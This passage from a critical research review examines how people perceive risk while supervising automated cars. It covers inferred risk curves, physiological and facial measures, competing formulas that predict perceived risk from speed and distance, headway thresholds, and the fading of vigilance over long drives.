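| Long moderate rise | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.2 |

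A viewer who rates the most dangerous moment will give both clips a 5, although the average risk in the second is more than twice as high.

He et al. found pairs of clips with similar peak risk but different average risk. In one clip, the car ahead braked, and the inferred risk peaked at 5.11 but averaged only 2.78. In another, the automated car followed closely the whole time, and the peak and average were both 5.41. They argue that a car designed only to avoid peaks could still leave people uneasy for long periods.

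A constant gap may well cause constant unease, but the ratings alone can't show that the second clip felt equally risky throughout. That is largely an assumption of the method. In the hard-braking events, the model's only pulse starts when the car ahead brakes. Before that, the model's curve is a level line set to fit the rating, so the peak and the average are identical. In these events and those where the automated car merged, 40% of the clips had a flat curve.

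The researchers also compared clips that viewers rated about 4. The average inferred risk was 3.30 when a vehicle moved over from the next lane and 1.97 when one merged and braked. They consider the similar ratings consistent with duration neglect, the tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moments and largely ignore how long it lasted. But they had asked viewers to rate the most dangerous moment, so viewers who ignored duration were following instructions. To test for duration neglect, the researchers would have to ask viewers how risky the clip was as a whole.

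### Rebuilding curves that were already known

He and colleagues tested the method on nine events from the simulator experiment that they had not used to set the shape of the pulses. They divided each 18-second recording of continuous ratings into three parts and kept only the highest value in each, plus the first and last values of the recording. The method rebuilt the whole curve from these five numbers. The typical error was 0.29 on the 10-point scale. The average rank correlation between the real and rebuilt curves, which measures how well they rise and fall together, was 0.72.

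The rebuilt curve correlated significantly with people's ratings in eight of the nine events. In the other, the ratings hardly changed, and the curve did not follow their small changes even though its error was only 0.27. A small error can therefore just mean that the ratings were nearly flat. The significance tests are also weaker evidence than they appear, because each recording has 180 readings taken a tenth of a second apart, and neighbouring readings are nearly identical. The researchers do not report how well straight lines through the same five numbers would have matched the ratings, which would be a useful comparison.

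A bigger limitation is that the test started from the true high points of a continuous recording. Online viewers instead had to recall the worst moment after the clip ended, and they gave no separate ratings for the start and end of the event. The test shows that the method can fill the gaps between accurate measurements, but it doesn't show whether online ratings are accurate.

Some evidence suggests that the risk curves inferred from online viewers might match the continuous ratings of people in the simulator. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be the same simulator experiment, in which the peak force of people's presses corresponded well with the risk they reported afterwards. Researchers could test the match more directly by comparing the curves with the continuous ratings,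 since the merging events were the same online and in the simulator.

The continuous ratings covered only one of the four types of event, the one in which a vehicle merged and then braked. He et al. argue that the same basic manoeuvres occur in the other types. Their argument is reasonable for a car braking ahead, but people may respond differently when their own car is merging.

They also warn against using the curves to determine exactly when risk peaked within a clip. This makes the method less useful for studying supervision, because a one-second delay in noticing a danger can leave too little time to brake.

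### What matters as risk rises and as it falls

He and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the curves from the vehicles' motion so they could find out what the curves depended on. For events left out of training, the network's typical error was 0.51 points, far smaller than the errors of two formulas that compute risk from motion. Some of the same researchers had developed one of those formulas.

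They then estimated how much each measurement contributed to the network's predictions by calculating its Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction when that measurement is added to different sets of the others. The researchers sorted the measurements into "conflict cues", such as closing speed, acceleration and how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a crash, and "stability cues", such as the gap and the vehicles' speeds.

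| Inferred risk | Share of conflict cues when risk is steady | Share when risk is rising |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 42.5% | 58.2% |
| High | 40.0% | 59.1% |

The network relied more on the gap and the speeds when risk was falling. Their share was typically about 10 percentage points higher than when risk was rising in the same event. A driver might do something similar, first reacting to a car that brakes and then checking whether there is enough room.

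But these shares describe the network, and He and colleagues caution against treating them as evidence of what happens in the brain. The method may also have produced part of the pattern. The curves rise after braking and lane changes because the researchers placed the pulses there, which is also when acceleration and closing speed change most. A network could therefore learn to rely on these cues during a rise even if viewers had paid attention only to the gap. The measurements are also related, because a gap shrinks when one car closes on another, so the split of credit between them is somewhat arbitrary.

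The original ratings are more direct evidence because the researchers set the gap, speed and braking themselves. In the hard-braking events, the gap had by far the largest effect, with an effect size of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.02 for cruising speed and 0.01 for how hard the car ahead braked. This comparison understates the effect of braking, because braking can only influence ratings of clips from the moment it starts, whereas the starting gap also influences ratings of the first clip.

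The importance of the gap is surprising, because drivers in the on-road study by Stapel and colleagues rarely reported risk when they were within 0.8 seconds of the vehicle ahead. Perhaps a short gap looks more dangerous on a screen than it feels from the driver's seat. Some of the simulated gaps were also much shorter than 0.8 seconds.

### Pupils and heart rate

If the inferred curves reflect what people felt, their bodies might have reacted too. The simulator study also recorded the pupil size and heart rate of its 25 participants. Across the nine test events, a higher peak in inferred risk tended to go with a larger pupil response (correlation 0.47) but a smaller heart response (−0.35). Neither correlation was significant, so the size of the body's response did not reliably indicate perceived risk.

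He et al. found the timing of the body signals more encouraging. They shifted each signal up to 3 seconds earlier or later until it best matched the inferred risk curve. The median shifts showed the pupils responding 0.40 seconds before the inferred risk and the heart 2.5 seconds after it. They see this as a plausible sequence in which the body is quickly alerted, the person reports the risk, and the heart then responds more slowly.

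The results for individual events don't support that sequence very well.

| | Median for all nine events | Events with a significant match | Timing in those events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 0.4 s before | 4 | 0.4 s before, 0.1 s before, simultaneous, 1.1 s after |
| Heart rate | 2.5 s after | 3 | 1.1 s before, simultaneous, simultaneous |

The heart signal never lagged behind the inferred risk in events where the two matched significantly. The median lag of 2.5 seconds comes from the other events. In three of those, the best-fitting shift was 3 seconds, the longest the researchers allowed, which often happens when two signals don't really match. The researchers also compared the body signals with the reconstructed risk curves, although they had people's actual continuous ratings for the same events.

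### Ratings and skin responses among pedestrians

Sweating makes the skin conduct electricity better, so two electrodes on the fingers can detect small bursts of arousal. People can't control these responses consciously.

Petit, Charron and Mars (2021), in *Risk Assessment by a Passenger of an Autonomous Vehicle Among Pedestrians*, compared skin responses with continuous ratings of risk. Twenty people sat in the driver's seat of a simulated self-driving car that they could not control. It drove at 30 km/h along a street without lanes and swerved around 32 pedestrians, one every 25 seconds. Participants used one hand to rate the risk of collision throughout the drive and wore the electrodes on the other. The researchers varied when the car began to swerve (2 to 3.5 seconds before it would have hit the pedestrian) and how much room it left when passing (0.5 to 1.5 metres).

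People rated the risk highest when the car swerved latest. Timing may not be the only reason, because the researchers tested the latest swerve at only one passing distance. The paper's text and table give different values for that distance. If it was the shortest one tested, the ratings could partly reflect how close the car came to the pedestrian.

The experiment also gives some direct support to the idea that peak ratings miss part of perceived risk. Petit and colleagues found no clear evidence that passing distance affected peak ratings, but it did affect the area under the rating curve, which combines how high a rating was with how long it lasted. These curves were people's own continuous ratings, so the difference does not depend on any assumed pulse.

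Skin responses were less sensitive than the ratings. Passing a pedestrian produced no detectable skin response in 46% of cases. Larger responses were more likely when the car swerved late, but passing distance had no clear effect on them. The lack of a detectable response therefore does not show that a passenger felt safe.

The same team then tested 27 licensed drivers in more varied encounters (Petit, Charron and Mars, 2023, *Subjective risk and associated electrodermal activity of a self-driving car passenger*). This time the car drove straight on while pedestrians crossed its path. The researchers varied seven things, but only two clearly affected the ratings. People felt more at risk when the pedestrian came within 1.5 metres instead of 2.5, and when the pedestrian crossed in front of the car instead of behind it.

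Ratings did not clearly differ between 20 and 30 km/h, although a collision at the higher speed would involve 2.25 times the energy. People were rating the risk of a collision, which many would take to mean how likely one was, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that they ignored severity.

In both experiments, the number of skin responses followed people's ratings more closely than it followed what the car and the pedestrians did. Petit and colleagues treat the rating as slow, conscious analysis and the skin response as fast, automatic feeling, and conclude that the two are related. That distinction seems too sharp, because someone who turns a knob within a second or two of seeing a pedestrian may well be reporting a feeling. Turning the knob also takes attention and movement, which could set off a skin response. Comparing these participants with a group that only watched would show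 how much the rating task adds to the skin responses.

### Brain imaging

*How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?* (Perello-March, Burns and colleagues, 2023) looked for signs of perceived risk in the front of the brain. The study used a headset that shines infrared light through the skull to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. More oxygen-rich blood suggests that nearby brain tissue is more active, although the change takes 3 to 5 seconds to appear.

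The data came from 18 people in a simulator with a full-size car surrounded by a screen. The car drove itself through suburbs and then through a busy city centre in heavy rain, for two minutes each. Finally, a lorry came sideways towards it at high speed, and the car swerved into a garden fence. After the drive, people gave the ordinary driving a median risk rating of 3 out of 7 and the lorry a 5.5.

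Blood oxygen rose in several brain areas when the lorry appeared, in two of them very clearly (p < .001). The evidence from ordinary driving is much weaker. Of the 30 tests on ordinary driving, which covered ten brain areas and three measures of blood oxygen, four were significant, with p-values between .029 and .039. Chance alone would produce one or two. The clearest rise came as the car entered the city centre, but the two later stretches in the centre did not differ significantly from rest.

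Even the response to the lorry is hard to attribute to perceived risk. A sudden event also surprises people and gives them more to look at, and the resting measurement took place in silence with the screen off. The lorry also always came last. The researchers would need an equally sudden but harmless event to separate risk from surprise.

Perello-March and colleagues take activity in brain areas linked to distrust and decision-making as a sign that people were judging whether the car could cope. But each of these areas is involved in many kinds of thinking, so activity there can't show what someone was thinking about. The researchers also suggest that participants could have resumed driving if necessary, but they did not test this and had told participants beforehand that they would not need to take over.

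### Faces

A camera would be far more practical than electrodes or a headset, and carmakers already install cameras to check whether drivers are paying attention. Van Elburg and colleagues tested whether software could tell from a person's face whether they felt unsafe.

Thirty-two people rode in a moving simulator that reproduced motion recorded in a real car. The simulated car took a corner and stopped at a stop sign, either calmly or more abruptly, and sometimes a pedestrian crossed in front of it. Throughout the ride, participants turned a knob to rate their comfort from 0 to 10. Comfort differs somewhat from perceived risk, since taking a corner hard can be unpleasant without seeming dangerous.

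Comfort fell during cornering and braking and then recovered, sometimes to a higher level than before. With the calm driving style, a pedestrian in the road made no significant difference. With the abrupt style, the pedestrian roughly doubled the drop in comfort. Van Elburg and colleagues attribute this to severity, because braking too late would be much worse with someone in the road. This result is better evidence that severity matters than Xiang's correlation between ratings of danger and riskiness, because the car approached and braked in exactly the same way with and without the pedestrian.

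People's faces showed very little of this rise and fall in perceived risk. During the most uncomfortable drive, the abrupt one with the pedestrian, 15 of the 24 participants with usable data showed no detectable reaction. Of the other nine, eight looked happy at some point and four looked surprised. Fear was never the main expression. Participants may have been smiling with relief or amusement, and many said they had enjoyed the experience.

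The software is known to be poor at recognising fear, which it sometimes labels as sadness or surprise, but the researchers watched the videos themselves and found no visible reactions it had missed. Facial reactions were usually weaker or absent when people experienced the same drive again, while their comfort ratings stayed fairly similar. An earlier simulator study they describe classified more than 31,000 images of passengers' faces in critical situations and found that 94% were neutral, 4% were happy and none were fearful. Real danger might produce clearer expressions, but a system that relies on fearful expressions would probably miss a lot of unease.

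Van Elburg and colleagues are more hopeful about skin conductance, and trained a neural network to predict comfort from it. The average error was 1.66 points using skin conductance alone, 1.33 using the car's acceleration alone, and 1.35 using both, so adding skin conductance did not improve on acceleration alone. However, everyone experienced the same few recorded drives, which meant the network could learn how people usually felt at each point in them. On an unfamiliar road, acceleration would probably predict comfort less well, and skin conductance might help.

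## Formulas that predict perceived risk from speed and distance

In the moving simulator, the car's acceleration predicted people's comfort better than measurements of their skin did. If motion alone can predict how a ride feels, an automated car could estimate its driver's perceived risk from its own sensors and leave more room before the driver becomes uneasy. Researchers have proposed several formulas for estimating perceived risk this way. Some fit average ratings very well, which shows that perceived risk follows parts of the measurable hazard, mainly the gap and the closing speed. But researchers fitted the formulas to ratings and driving behaviour, not to crashes.

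### Merging and braking vehicles

He, Stapel and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, asked 25 people to supervise a simulated Level 2 car driving at 100 km/h on a motorway. In nine types of event, another vehicle merged 5, 15 or 25 metres in front of the car, and the traffic ahead then braked at 2, 5 or 8 metres per second squared. In a tenth, the vehicle ahead braked hard without any merging. Everyone experienced each type twice. They could brake or accelerate, but not steer. After each event, they rated how dangerous it had been and how much they trusted the automation.

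The researchers then searched for the combination of factors that best predicted the danger ratings, which ran from 0 to 10. With braking written as a positive number, their formula is:

perceived risk = 9.38 − 2.47 × ln(smallest gap) + 0.20 × braking − 0.038 × years licensed + 0.47 if the driver is a woman

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the gap is in metres. For a man who has held a licence for 20 years, the predicted rating is 3.9 if the vehicle ahead brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the gap shrinks to 10 metres. The rating rises to 5.6 if the gap shrinks to 5 metres. Because of the logarithm, halving the gap always adds 1.7 points, whether from 20 metres to 10 or from 4 to 2.

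Trust depended on similar things: it was lower when the minimum time to collision was shorter and the braking harder, and higher among experienced drivers. Predicted trust was 2.5 points lower when the minimum time to collision was 2 seconds than when it was 10. Trust was 0.37 points higher the second time people encountered the same event, although the event was no safer. Merging made no difference to either rating beyond its effect on the gap.

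The formula accounts for 94% of the variation between the events' average ratings, but only 49% of the variation between individual ratings. As in the photograph study, averaging removes most of the disagreement between people. The typical error is 0.4 points for an event's average and 1.8 points for one person's rating.

Most of the formula's predictive power came from the gap, which alone accounted for 40% of the variation in individual ratings. But this experiment can't show that people judge risk by the gap, because the car's speed was normally 100 km/h, so a shorter gap nearly always meant a shorter headway and time to collision. When He and colleagues replaced the gap with either of those measures, the fit was only slightly worse.

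The effect of gender is doubtful. The data included at most six women, and the analysis treated 428 ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes such differences look more certain than they are.

The formula also covers only a narrow range of situations. Even in the mildest events, the headway fell to about 0.8 seconds. For the same driver and gentle braking, the predicted rating drops below zero once the gap exceeds about 39 metres, which is an ordinary following distance. At the dangerous end, the researchers excluded from the analysis three participants for whom the gap closed to almost nothing, including one who thought the car had crashed.

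### Four ways to calculate perceived risk

A formula based on the gap to the vehicle ahead can't account for a car drifting in from the side. In a 2023 paper, He and colleagues compared a new model, potential collision avoidance difficulty, with three others, including a version of their own regression formula.

**The regression model** drops the driver's personal details so that it can run continuously:

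risk = C₀ + C₁ × ln(gap) + C₂ × acceleration of the other vehicle

C₀, C₁ and C₂ are numbers fitted to the ratings. The researchers consider the formula valid only for gaps under 33 metres and braking between 2 and 8 metres per second squared.

**The probabilistic risk field** multiplies the energy of a possible crash by its probability. For a moving vehicle:

risk = ½ × M × β² × (closing speed)² × p

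M is the mass of one's own car, β is the other vehicle's share of the combined mass, and p is the probability of a collision. To find p, the model calculates how hard the other vehicle would have to accelerate or swerve for the two to collide in 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 seconds. It looks up how likely that acceleration is on a normal curve and keeps the highest of the four probabilities. For a stationary object, the formula is:

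risk = ½ × M × (closing speed)² × e^(−r/D)

Here r is the distance to the object, and D sets how quickly the risk decreases with distance. The formula uses a minimum of 0.001 for the exponential, so even a distant object carries a little risk.

**The driver's risk field** spreads a zone of concern over the road ahead. At a point x metres ahead and y metres to the side, its height is:

height = s × (x − v × t)² × e^(−y²/2σ²), where σ = m × x + c

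The car's speed is v, and t is how many seconds ahead the driver looks. The field's height falls to zero at the distance v × t. At 20 metres per second with a look-ahead of 3 seconds, that distance is 60 metres. An object 20 metres ahead then counts four times as much as one 40 metres ahead, because (20 − 60)² = 1,600 and (40 − 60)² = 400. The field's width, σ, starts at c (a quarter of the car's width) and grows with distance at the rate m. The parameter s scales the whole field. To get the risk, the model multiplies the field by a severity value wherever there is an obstacle and adds up the results. The model doesn't use the other vehicle's speed, so a parked car and a moving one at the same distance count equally.

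**The avoidance model** is based on the idea that a situation feels risky when a collision would be hard to avoid:

risk = A × (v ÷ v_ref)^α

A is the smallest change in the car's velocity that would take it off a collision course. Velocity includes direction, so the change can be braking, steering or both. The second factor represents severity and increases with the car's own speed, v. The reference speed, v_ref, can be the speed limit, and α sets how strongly speed affects this factor.

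The model checks whether two vehicles are on a collision course using a rule familiar to pilots. If another aircraft stays at the same place in the window and keeps getting bigger, the two will collide. The model also adjusts both vehicles' velocities for their current acceleration, then adds an allowance, always in the most dangerous direction, for what they might do next, such as brake suddenly.

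### One example, worked two ways

The difference between these approaches is easier to see next to a simpler formula. Kondoh (2019), in *Development of Individually Tailored Risk Feeling Formula*, a doctoral thesis from Waseda University, had ten men compare simulated following situations and say how many times riskier one felt than another. The formula that fitted their answers was:

risk feeling = 1 ÷ headway + 5 ÷ time to collision

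The headway term represents the danger that the car ahead might do something unexpected. The time-to-collision term represents the danger that already exists because the gap is closing. A risk feeling of 1 corresponds to following at the same speed with a headway of 1 second.

The car in the earlier example travels at 25 metres per second, 30 metres behind another travelling at 20 metres per second. Its headway is 1.2 seconds and its time to collision is 6 seconds, so the risk feeling is 1 ÷ 1.2 + 5 ÷ 6 = 1.67.

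In the avoidance model, the driver could avoid a collision by slowing down by 5 metres per second or by steering. If both cars are 1.8 metres wide, steering means moving 1.8 metres sideways within 6 seconds, which requires a sideways speed of 0.3 metres per second. The model uses the smallest change, so A is about 0.3.

If the car ahead speeds up to 25 metres per second, the risk feeling only halves, to 0.83, because the headway is still short. But the cars are no longer on a collision course, so A is zero. Without an allowance for uncertainty, the avoidance model predicts no risk, however close together the cars are.

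| | Closing at 5 m/s | Equal speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Kondoh's risk feeling | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| Avoidance difficulty, no allowance (m/s) | 0.30 | 0 |
| Avoidance difficulty, allowance of 3 m/s | 0.48 | 0.18 |

The last row assumes that the driver allows for the car ahead suddenly going 3 metres per second slower. The two formulas then largely agree. In fact, when one car follows another in the same lane, they have almost the same form:

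- avoidance difficulty ≈ car width × (closing speed + allowance) ÷ gap
- Kondoh's risk feeling = 5 × (closing speed + own speed ÷ 5) ÷ gap

So Kondoh's formula works like an avoidance model in which the driver allows for the car ahead slowing by a fifth of the driver's own speed. Good predictions for car following therefore can't show which theory is right.

The formulas disagree about obstacles to one side. Suppose our car is travelling at 25 metres per second and a stationary car is 50 metres ahead. If the stationary car is directly in our path, the sideways speed needed to avoid it, A, is about 0.9 metres per second. If it is 1.5 metres to the side, our car has to move only 0.3 metres, so A drops to 0.15 metres per second. Kondoh's formula gives 3.0 in both cases because it has no term for sideways position.

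The example also shows a weakness of the avoidance model as a measure of danger. The model includes only one other vehicle, so it treats a sideways escape as easy even if there is a barrier or a lorry in the next lane.

### How well the models fit

He and colleagues tested the four models on the merging experiment and on an older one, in which people drove a car by hand at 90 km/h and stationary obstacles suddenly appeared at various positions in front of it. They fitted each model to each dataset, then ran a harder test, using the settings from one dataset to predict the other. The numbers below are adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation in average ratings that a model accounts for.

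| Model | Merging | Obstacles | Merging, settings from obstacles | Obstacles, settings from merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Probabilistic field | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Driver's risk field | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Avoidance | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Only the avoidance model did well throughout. Without the allowance for uncertainty, its fit to the merging data fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The regression model failed on the obstacles mainly because it does not account for anything outside the car's own lane. It detected only 9% of the events that people rated as risky.

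However, a model can have a high R² and still make large errors. With settings from the obstacle data, the regression model had an R² of 0.88 on the merging data, but its typical error was 7.7 points on a 10-point scale. It put the events in nearly the right order but predicted far too much risk for all of them. The avoidance model's typical error on individual events was between 2.2 and 2.4 points in all four tests. On each dataset, the model that researchers had originally built from that dataset was slightly more accurate than the avoidance model.

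There is also reason to doubt that the avoidance model describes what happens in a driver's mind. One of its settings represents uncertainty about the forward speed of one's own car. The value that fit best was 0.80 metres per second in the merging data and 6.58 in the obstacle data. Perhaps people are about eight times as uncertain when driving by hand, but the setting may instead reflect other differences between the experiments.

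The severity factor is almost untested. In the merging data, any α from 0 to 2.5 gave an R² of at least 0.80, because the car's speed hardly varied. For the obstacles, the researchers set α to zero, which removes severity from the model.

The obstacle ratings may also favour the avoidance model. He and colleagues call them perceived risk, but also describe them as ratings of how much steering effort the obstacle required. If people were rating steering effort, a model that calculates the necessary change in velocity would naturally predict their answers.

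The researchers also compared the models' second-by-second predictions with how hard people in the merging experiment had pressed a sensor to show perceived risk. They did not report the results because people had pressed in a fixed pattern regardless of the risk at that moment, which made the timing of the presses unreliable. This is a problem for the later motorway clip study, which used presses from this experiment to set how quickly perceived risk rises and fades.

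### The driver's risk field on a test track

Simulators can't frighten people the way a real car can. For *A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk* (2021), Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues put eight professional Nissan test drivers in an automated Nissan Leaf on a track in Japan. Each drove five laps by hand and, on another day, supervised twelve automated laps. The car took a different line or speed on each automated lap and sometimes passed very close to the kerb.

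The researchers divided the track into 12 sectors: nine with curves, one with a van parked just outside the lane, and two with right-angled intersections. Nissan's safety rules required the drivers to be able to take over at any time, so they couldn't use a handset to rate risk and thought aloud instead. A sector counted as risky on a given lap if the driver said something like "scary" or "close to the curb", or took control.

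To calculate risk, the researchers gave each surface and object on the map a penalty: 0 for the road, 250 for the oncoming lane, 500 for the ground beside the road and 5,000 for the van. They laid the driver's risk field over this map and bent the field to follow the car's steering. They chose the penalties and the field's settings to match manual driving, and used the same values for all eight people.

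In manual driving, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.69 with how much people steered and 0.64 with how much they slowed down. People slowed down earlier than the formula predicted, probably because its 3-second look-ahead was too short.

For the automated laps, Kolekar and colleagues took the highest calculated risk in each sector, grouped the sectors by that value, and measured the proportion of risky sectors in each group. On the curves, this proportion rose from zero in the lowest group to nearly 100% in the highest, and an S-shaped function fitted it closely (r² = 0.98). The fit was looser at the parked van (r² = 0.59).

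The 0.98 measures how well a curve with four adjustable numbers fits 14 averages, not the share of sectors that the formula classified correctly. To measure that share, the researchers would have needed to choose a cut-off, such as a calculated risk of 1,000, and count how many risky sectors fell below it (misses) and how many others fell above it (false alarms). They reported neither rate, but sectors with middling values must have produced some of both.

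The clearest errors were at the intersections. The calculated risk there never exceeded 1,000, but five of the eight drivers voiced risk or took over when the calculated risk was in the lowest group. Kolekar and colleagues explain that an intersection adds road surface, which the formula treats as safe open space. People slow down there because they expect traffic. The formula includes only objects that are already present, so it misses vehicles that have not arrived yet, which account for much of the danger at an intersection.

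Like the formula, the New Zealand simulator participants underestimated the risk at intersections. The test drivers may have been warier because they were in a real car that was steering itself round a tight corner. They were also professionals, and an ordinary owner might have noticed less.

### Whether perceived risk has a threshold

All these formulas predict that risk changes smoothly with distance, at least at close range. Some psychologists think that drivers normally feel no risk and notice it only when a safety margin becomes too small. Others think that drivers always feel some risk and try to keep it at a preferred level.

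In *The influence of time headway on subjective driver states*, Siebert, Oehl and Pfister (2014) had 33 students follow another car in a simulator at fixed headways from 0.5 to 4 seconds, each tested at 50, 100 and 150 km/h. Ratings of risk stayed low and roughly level from 4 seconds down to 2, then rose steeply. At 4 seconds, most people chose the lowest rating, "no risk". Ratings of effort, difficulty and discomfort followed the same pattern. The study repeated an experiment by Lewis-Evans and others, who had found a similar threshold with 40 drivers at 50 km/h.

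Kondoh found instead that perceived risk was roughly proportional to speed when ten men compared following a vehicle at different speeds, always 20 metres behind it. Headways ranged from 3.5 seconds at the lowest speed to 0.5 seconds at the highest, and there was no sign that perceived risk stayed constant above 2 seconds.

The results conflict less than they seem to. At a fixed gap, driving faster shortens the time headway, so both experiments show that shorter headways feel riskier. Kondoh's formula also predicts that speed makes no difference if the headway stays the same, and the ratings in Siebert's experiment were similar at all three speeds.

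Even the threshold may partly be a matter of how the results are plotted. If perceived risk is proportional to 1 ÷ headway, it changes like this:

| Headway (seconds) | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ÷ headway | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

As headway shortens from 4 to 2.5 seconds, the predicted risk rises by 0.15. From 2 to 0.5 seconds, it rises by 1.5. Plotted against headway, this smooth curve looks almost flat and then suddenly steep. Siebert and colleagues fitted separate straight lines to the two ranges, which would suggest a threshold even if there were none. In the range of longer headways, risk ratings rose slightly as headway shortened at all three speeds, though only the rise at 150 km/h was significant.

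How participants could answer also matters. Kondoh's participants had to say how many times riskier one scene was than another, so they could not answer that neither was risky. Siebert's participants could report no risk, and most did at the longest headway. This suggests that there is a real threshold for *noticing* risk, but it is uncertain where it lies. In the on-road study by Stapel and colleagues, supervising drivers seldom reported risk even at headways below 0.8 seconds.

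### Why a good fit is not a measure of danger

At the same headway, people rated following at 150 km/h about as risky as following at 50 km/h, although a car has nine times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed. With a headway of 1.5 seconds, they judged the distance "unpleasant" at 50 km/h but "harmless" at the higher speeds. Siebert and colleagues suggest that 50 km/h may have felt too slow for the simulated country road. A formula that predicted these ratings perfectly would have to ignore most of the extra energy, so it would be poor at predicting how severe a crash might be.

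Wet roads are another example, because none of the formulas above includes the grip of the tyres. A car travelling at 25 metres per second needs 39 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and 78 metres if the road is so slippery that it can brake at only half that rate. The formulas could match people's ratings on dry roads perfectly and still predict the same risk on ice for the same speeds and distances.

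The costs in Kolekar's formula have the same limitation. Hitting the van counts as ten times worse than leaving the road because those values helped reproduce how people drove, not because anyone measured the harm. If drivers overlook roadside power poles, a formula fitted to their driving will give the poles too little weight.

A formula for perceived risk can be useful even if it doesn't measure danger. An automated car could calculate the actual hazard separately and compare it with the predicted perceived risk. A warning would help most when the hazard is high and the predicted perceived risk is low, because the supervising driver is then unlikely to intervene. To find out whether such a formula also measures danger, researchers would have to check whether it predicts crashes.

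### Newer models and individual drivers

*Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction* (2025) proposes a different kind of warning, in which the car would sound an alert or vibrate the seat when the driver's predicted perceived risk passed a threshold. A neural network predicts perceived risk from the driver's personal characteristics, the car's motion and the surroundings, using videos made from recordings of real driving. If the prediction is accurate, though, the warning will mostly come when the driver already feels at risk, and hazards the driver tends to overlook will not trigger it.

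*Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (2025) builds a threshold into the formula. Another road user adds to perceived risk only if it is about to enter a zone around the car, whose length depends on a chosen headway. Inside the zone, the risk depends on the energy of the relative motion and decreases with time and distance. Outside it, perceived risk depends only on the car's own motion. This fits the finding that people report little risk at long headways, but the model therefore can't represent unease about something further away.

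Neural networks are an alternative to these formulas. *Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour* (He, 2024) compared them with the avoidance model and the driver's risk field on the large set of motorway clips. The distance to other road users and uncertainty about what they would do were especially important, which fits the avoidance model. But a network is harder to inspect than a formula, and it may predict badly for kinds of event missing from its training data.

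A formula that predicts what a driver feels does not necessarily predict what that driver will do. Kondoh found that people differed little in how they perceived a car getting closer, but considerably in when they braked. Adjusting the formula to each driver made it better at distinguishing braking from merely lifting off the accelerator. In the merging experiment by He and colleagues, only 7 of the 25 people braked, although all saw the same hazardous merges. Those seven gave higher risk ratings and trusted the automation less, but people often gave a high rating without intervening.

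## Supervising an automated car for longer than a clip

Most of the ratings described so far came from clips or staged events lasting less than a minute, and people knew there was something to judge because they were asked for a rating. A supervising driver may go for hours without needing to do anything. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of 20 studies of partially automated driving, cites an estimate that drivers of one such vehicle had to step in only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles per hour.

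People who watch for rare events get worse at noticing them over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In laboratory tasks, most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes. If supervising a car works the same way, a driver will usually have gotten worse at noticing danger long before the first danger appears.

### An hour in a Tesla

Only two of the 20 studies in the review took place on real roads. In one of them, *80 MPH and out-of-the-loop* (Biondi, Lohani and colleagues, 2018), 22 people aged 21 to 35 drove a Tesla Model S on a quiet interstate west of Salt Lake City. They drove 63 miles out and 63 miles back, once by hand and once with Autopilot on, with a 15-minute break in between. None had used a Level 2 system before.

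Every five minutes, a small motor on the driver's arm vibrated. The driver pressed a switch as quickly as possible, then reported whether their mind had been on the driving. The researchers kept the vibrations rare so that the test would not keep people alert. At those speeds, each drive was long enough for only about ten vibrations.

People took an average of 1,068 milliseconds to respond with Autopilot on and 879 when driving by hand. At 80 miles per hour, a car covers almost 7 metres in the extra 189 milliseconds. The estimate is rough because it comes from 18 people. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 340 milliseconds. Heart rate was slightly lower with Autopilot on (72 beats per minute, against 75), and videos showed some participants yawning or struggling to keep their eyes open.

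Yet people did not report significantly more mind-wandering with Autopilot on. Biondi and colleagues suggest that having too little to do also makes people worse at noticing their own state. If so, a supervising driver may feel alert without being alert. The study could also have missed a real difference, because people answered only about ten times per drive, on a three-point scale.

The study provides little evidence about change over time. McWilliams and Ward report that responses were slower in the second half of the Autopilot drive, but Biondi and colleagues plotted the two halves without publishing a test of the difference. People also noticed nearly every vibration, so the experiment measured how quickly they pressed a switch and can't show whether they would have missed a danger on the road.

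### Forty minutes of stopped cars

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had participants sit in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards. Their detection rate fell steeply and their reactions slowed. According to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning. Participants also found the task demanding and stressful.

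The same three researchers then ran a follow-up with 60 drivers and almost the same procedure. The car drove itself at 60 miles per hour along a straight, foggy road. Grey Audis waited at the junctions, and about one in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the participant's lane. Each Audi was visible for a third of a second, and participants had to press a button if it was sticking out. Detection dropped after the first ten minutes and then roughly levelled off, as in the laboratory tasks. People also became worse at telling the dangerous Audis from the safe ones.

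This task is an unusual version of supervising a car because the events are so frequent. An Audi appeared every two or four seconds, so each participant judged 600 or 1,200 of them, including 32 or 64 dangerous ones. Participants saw roughly one hazard per mile, compared with one intervention every 150 to 250 miles in the estimate above.

The follow-up found that people missed more hazards when the Audis came faster, or when it was harder to predict which side they would be on. The researchers concluded that monitoring overloads people, whereas Biondi and colleagues attribute the decline to having too little to do. Both explanations could be right for the task each group studied, since making 30 judgements a minute can exhaust people and watching an empty interstate can bore them. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement*,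 write that too much or too little mental workload can harm vigilance. Most motorway supervision is probably closer to watching an empty interstate.

### Does automation make attention fade faster?

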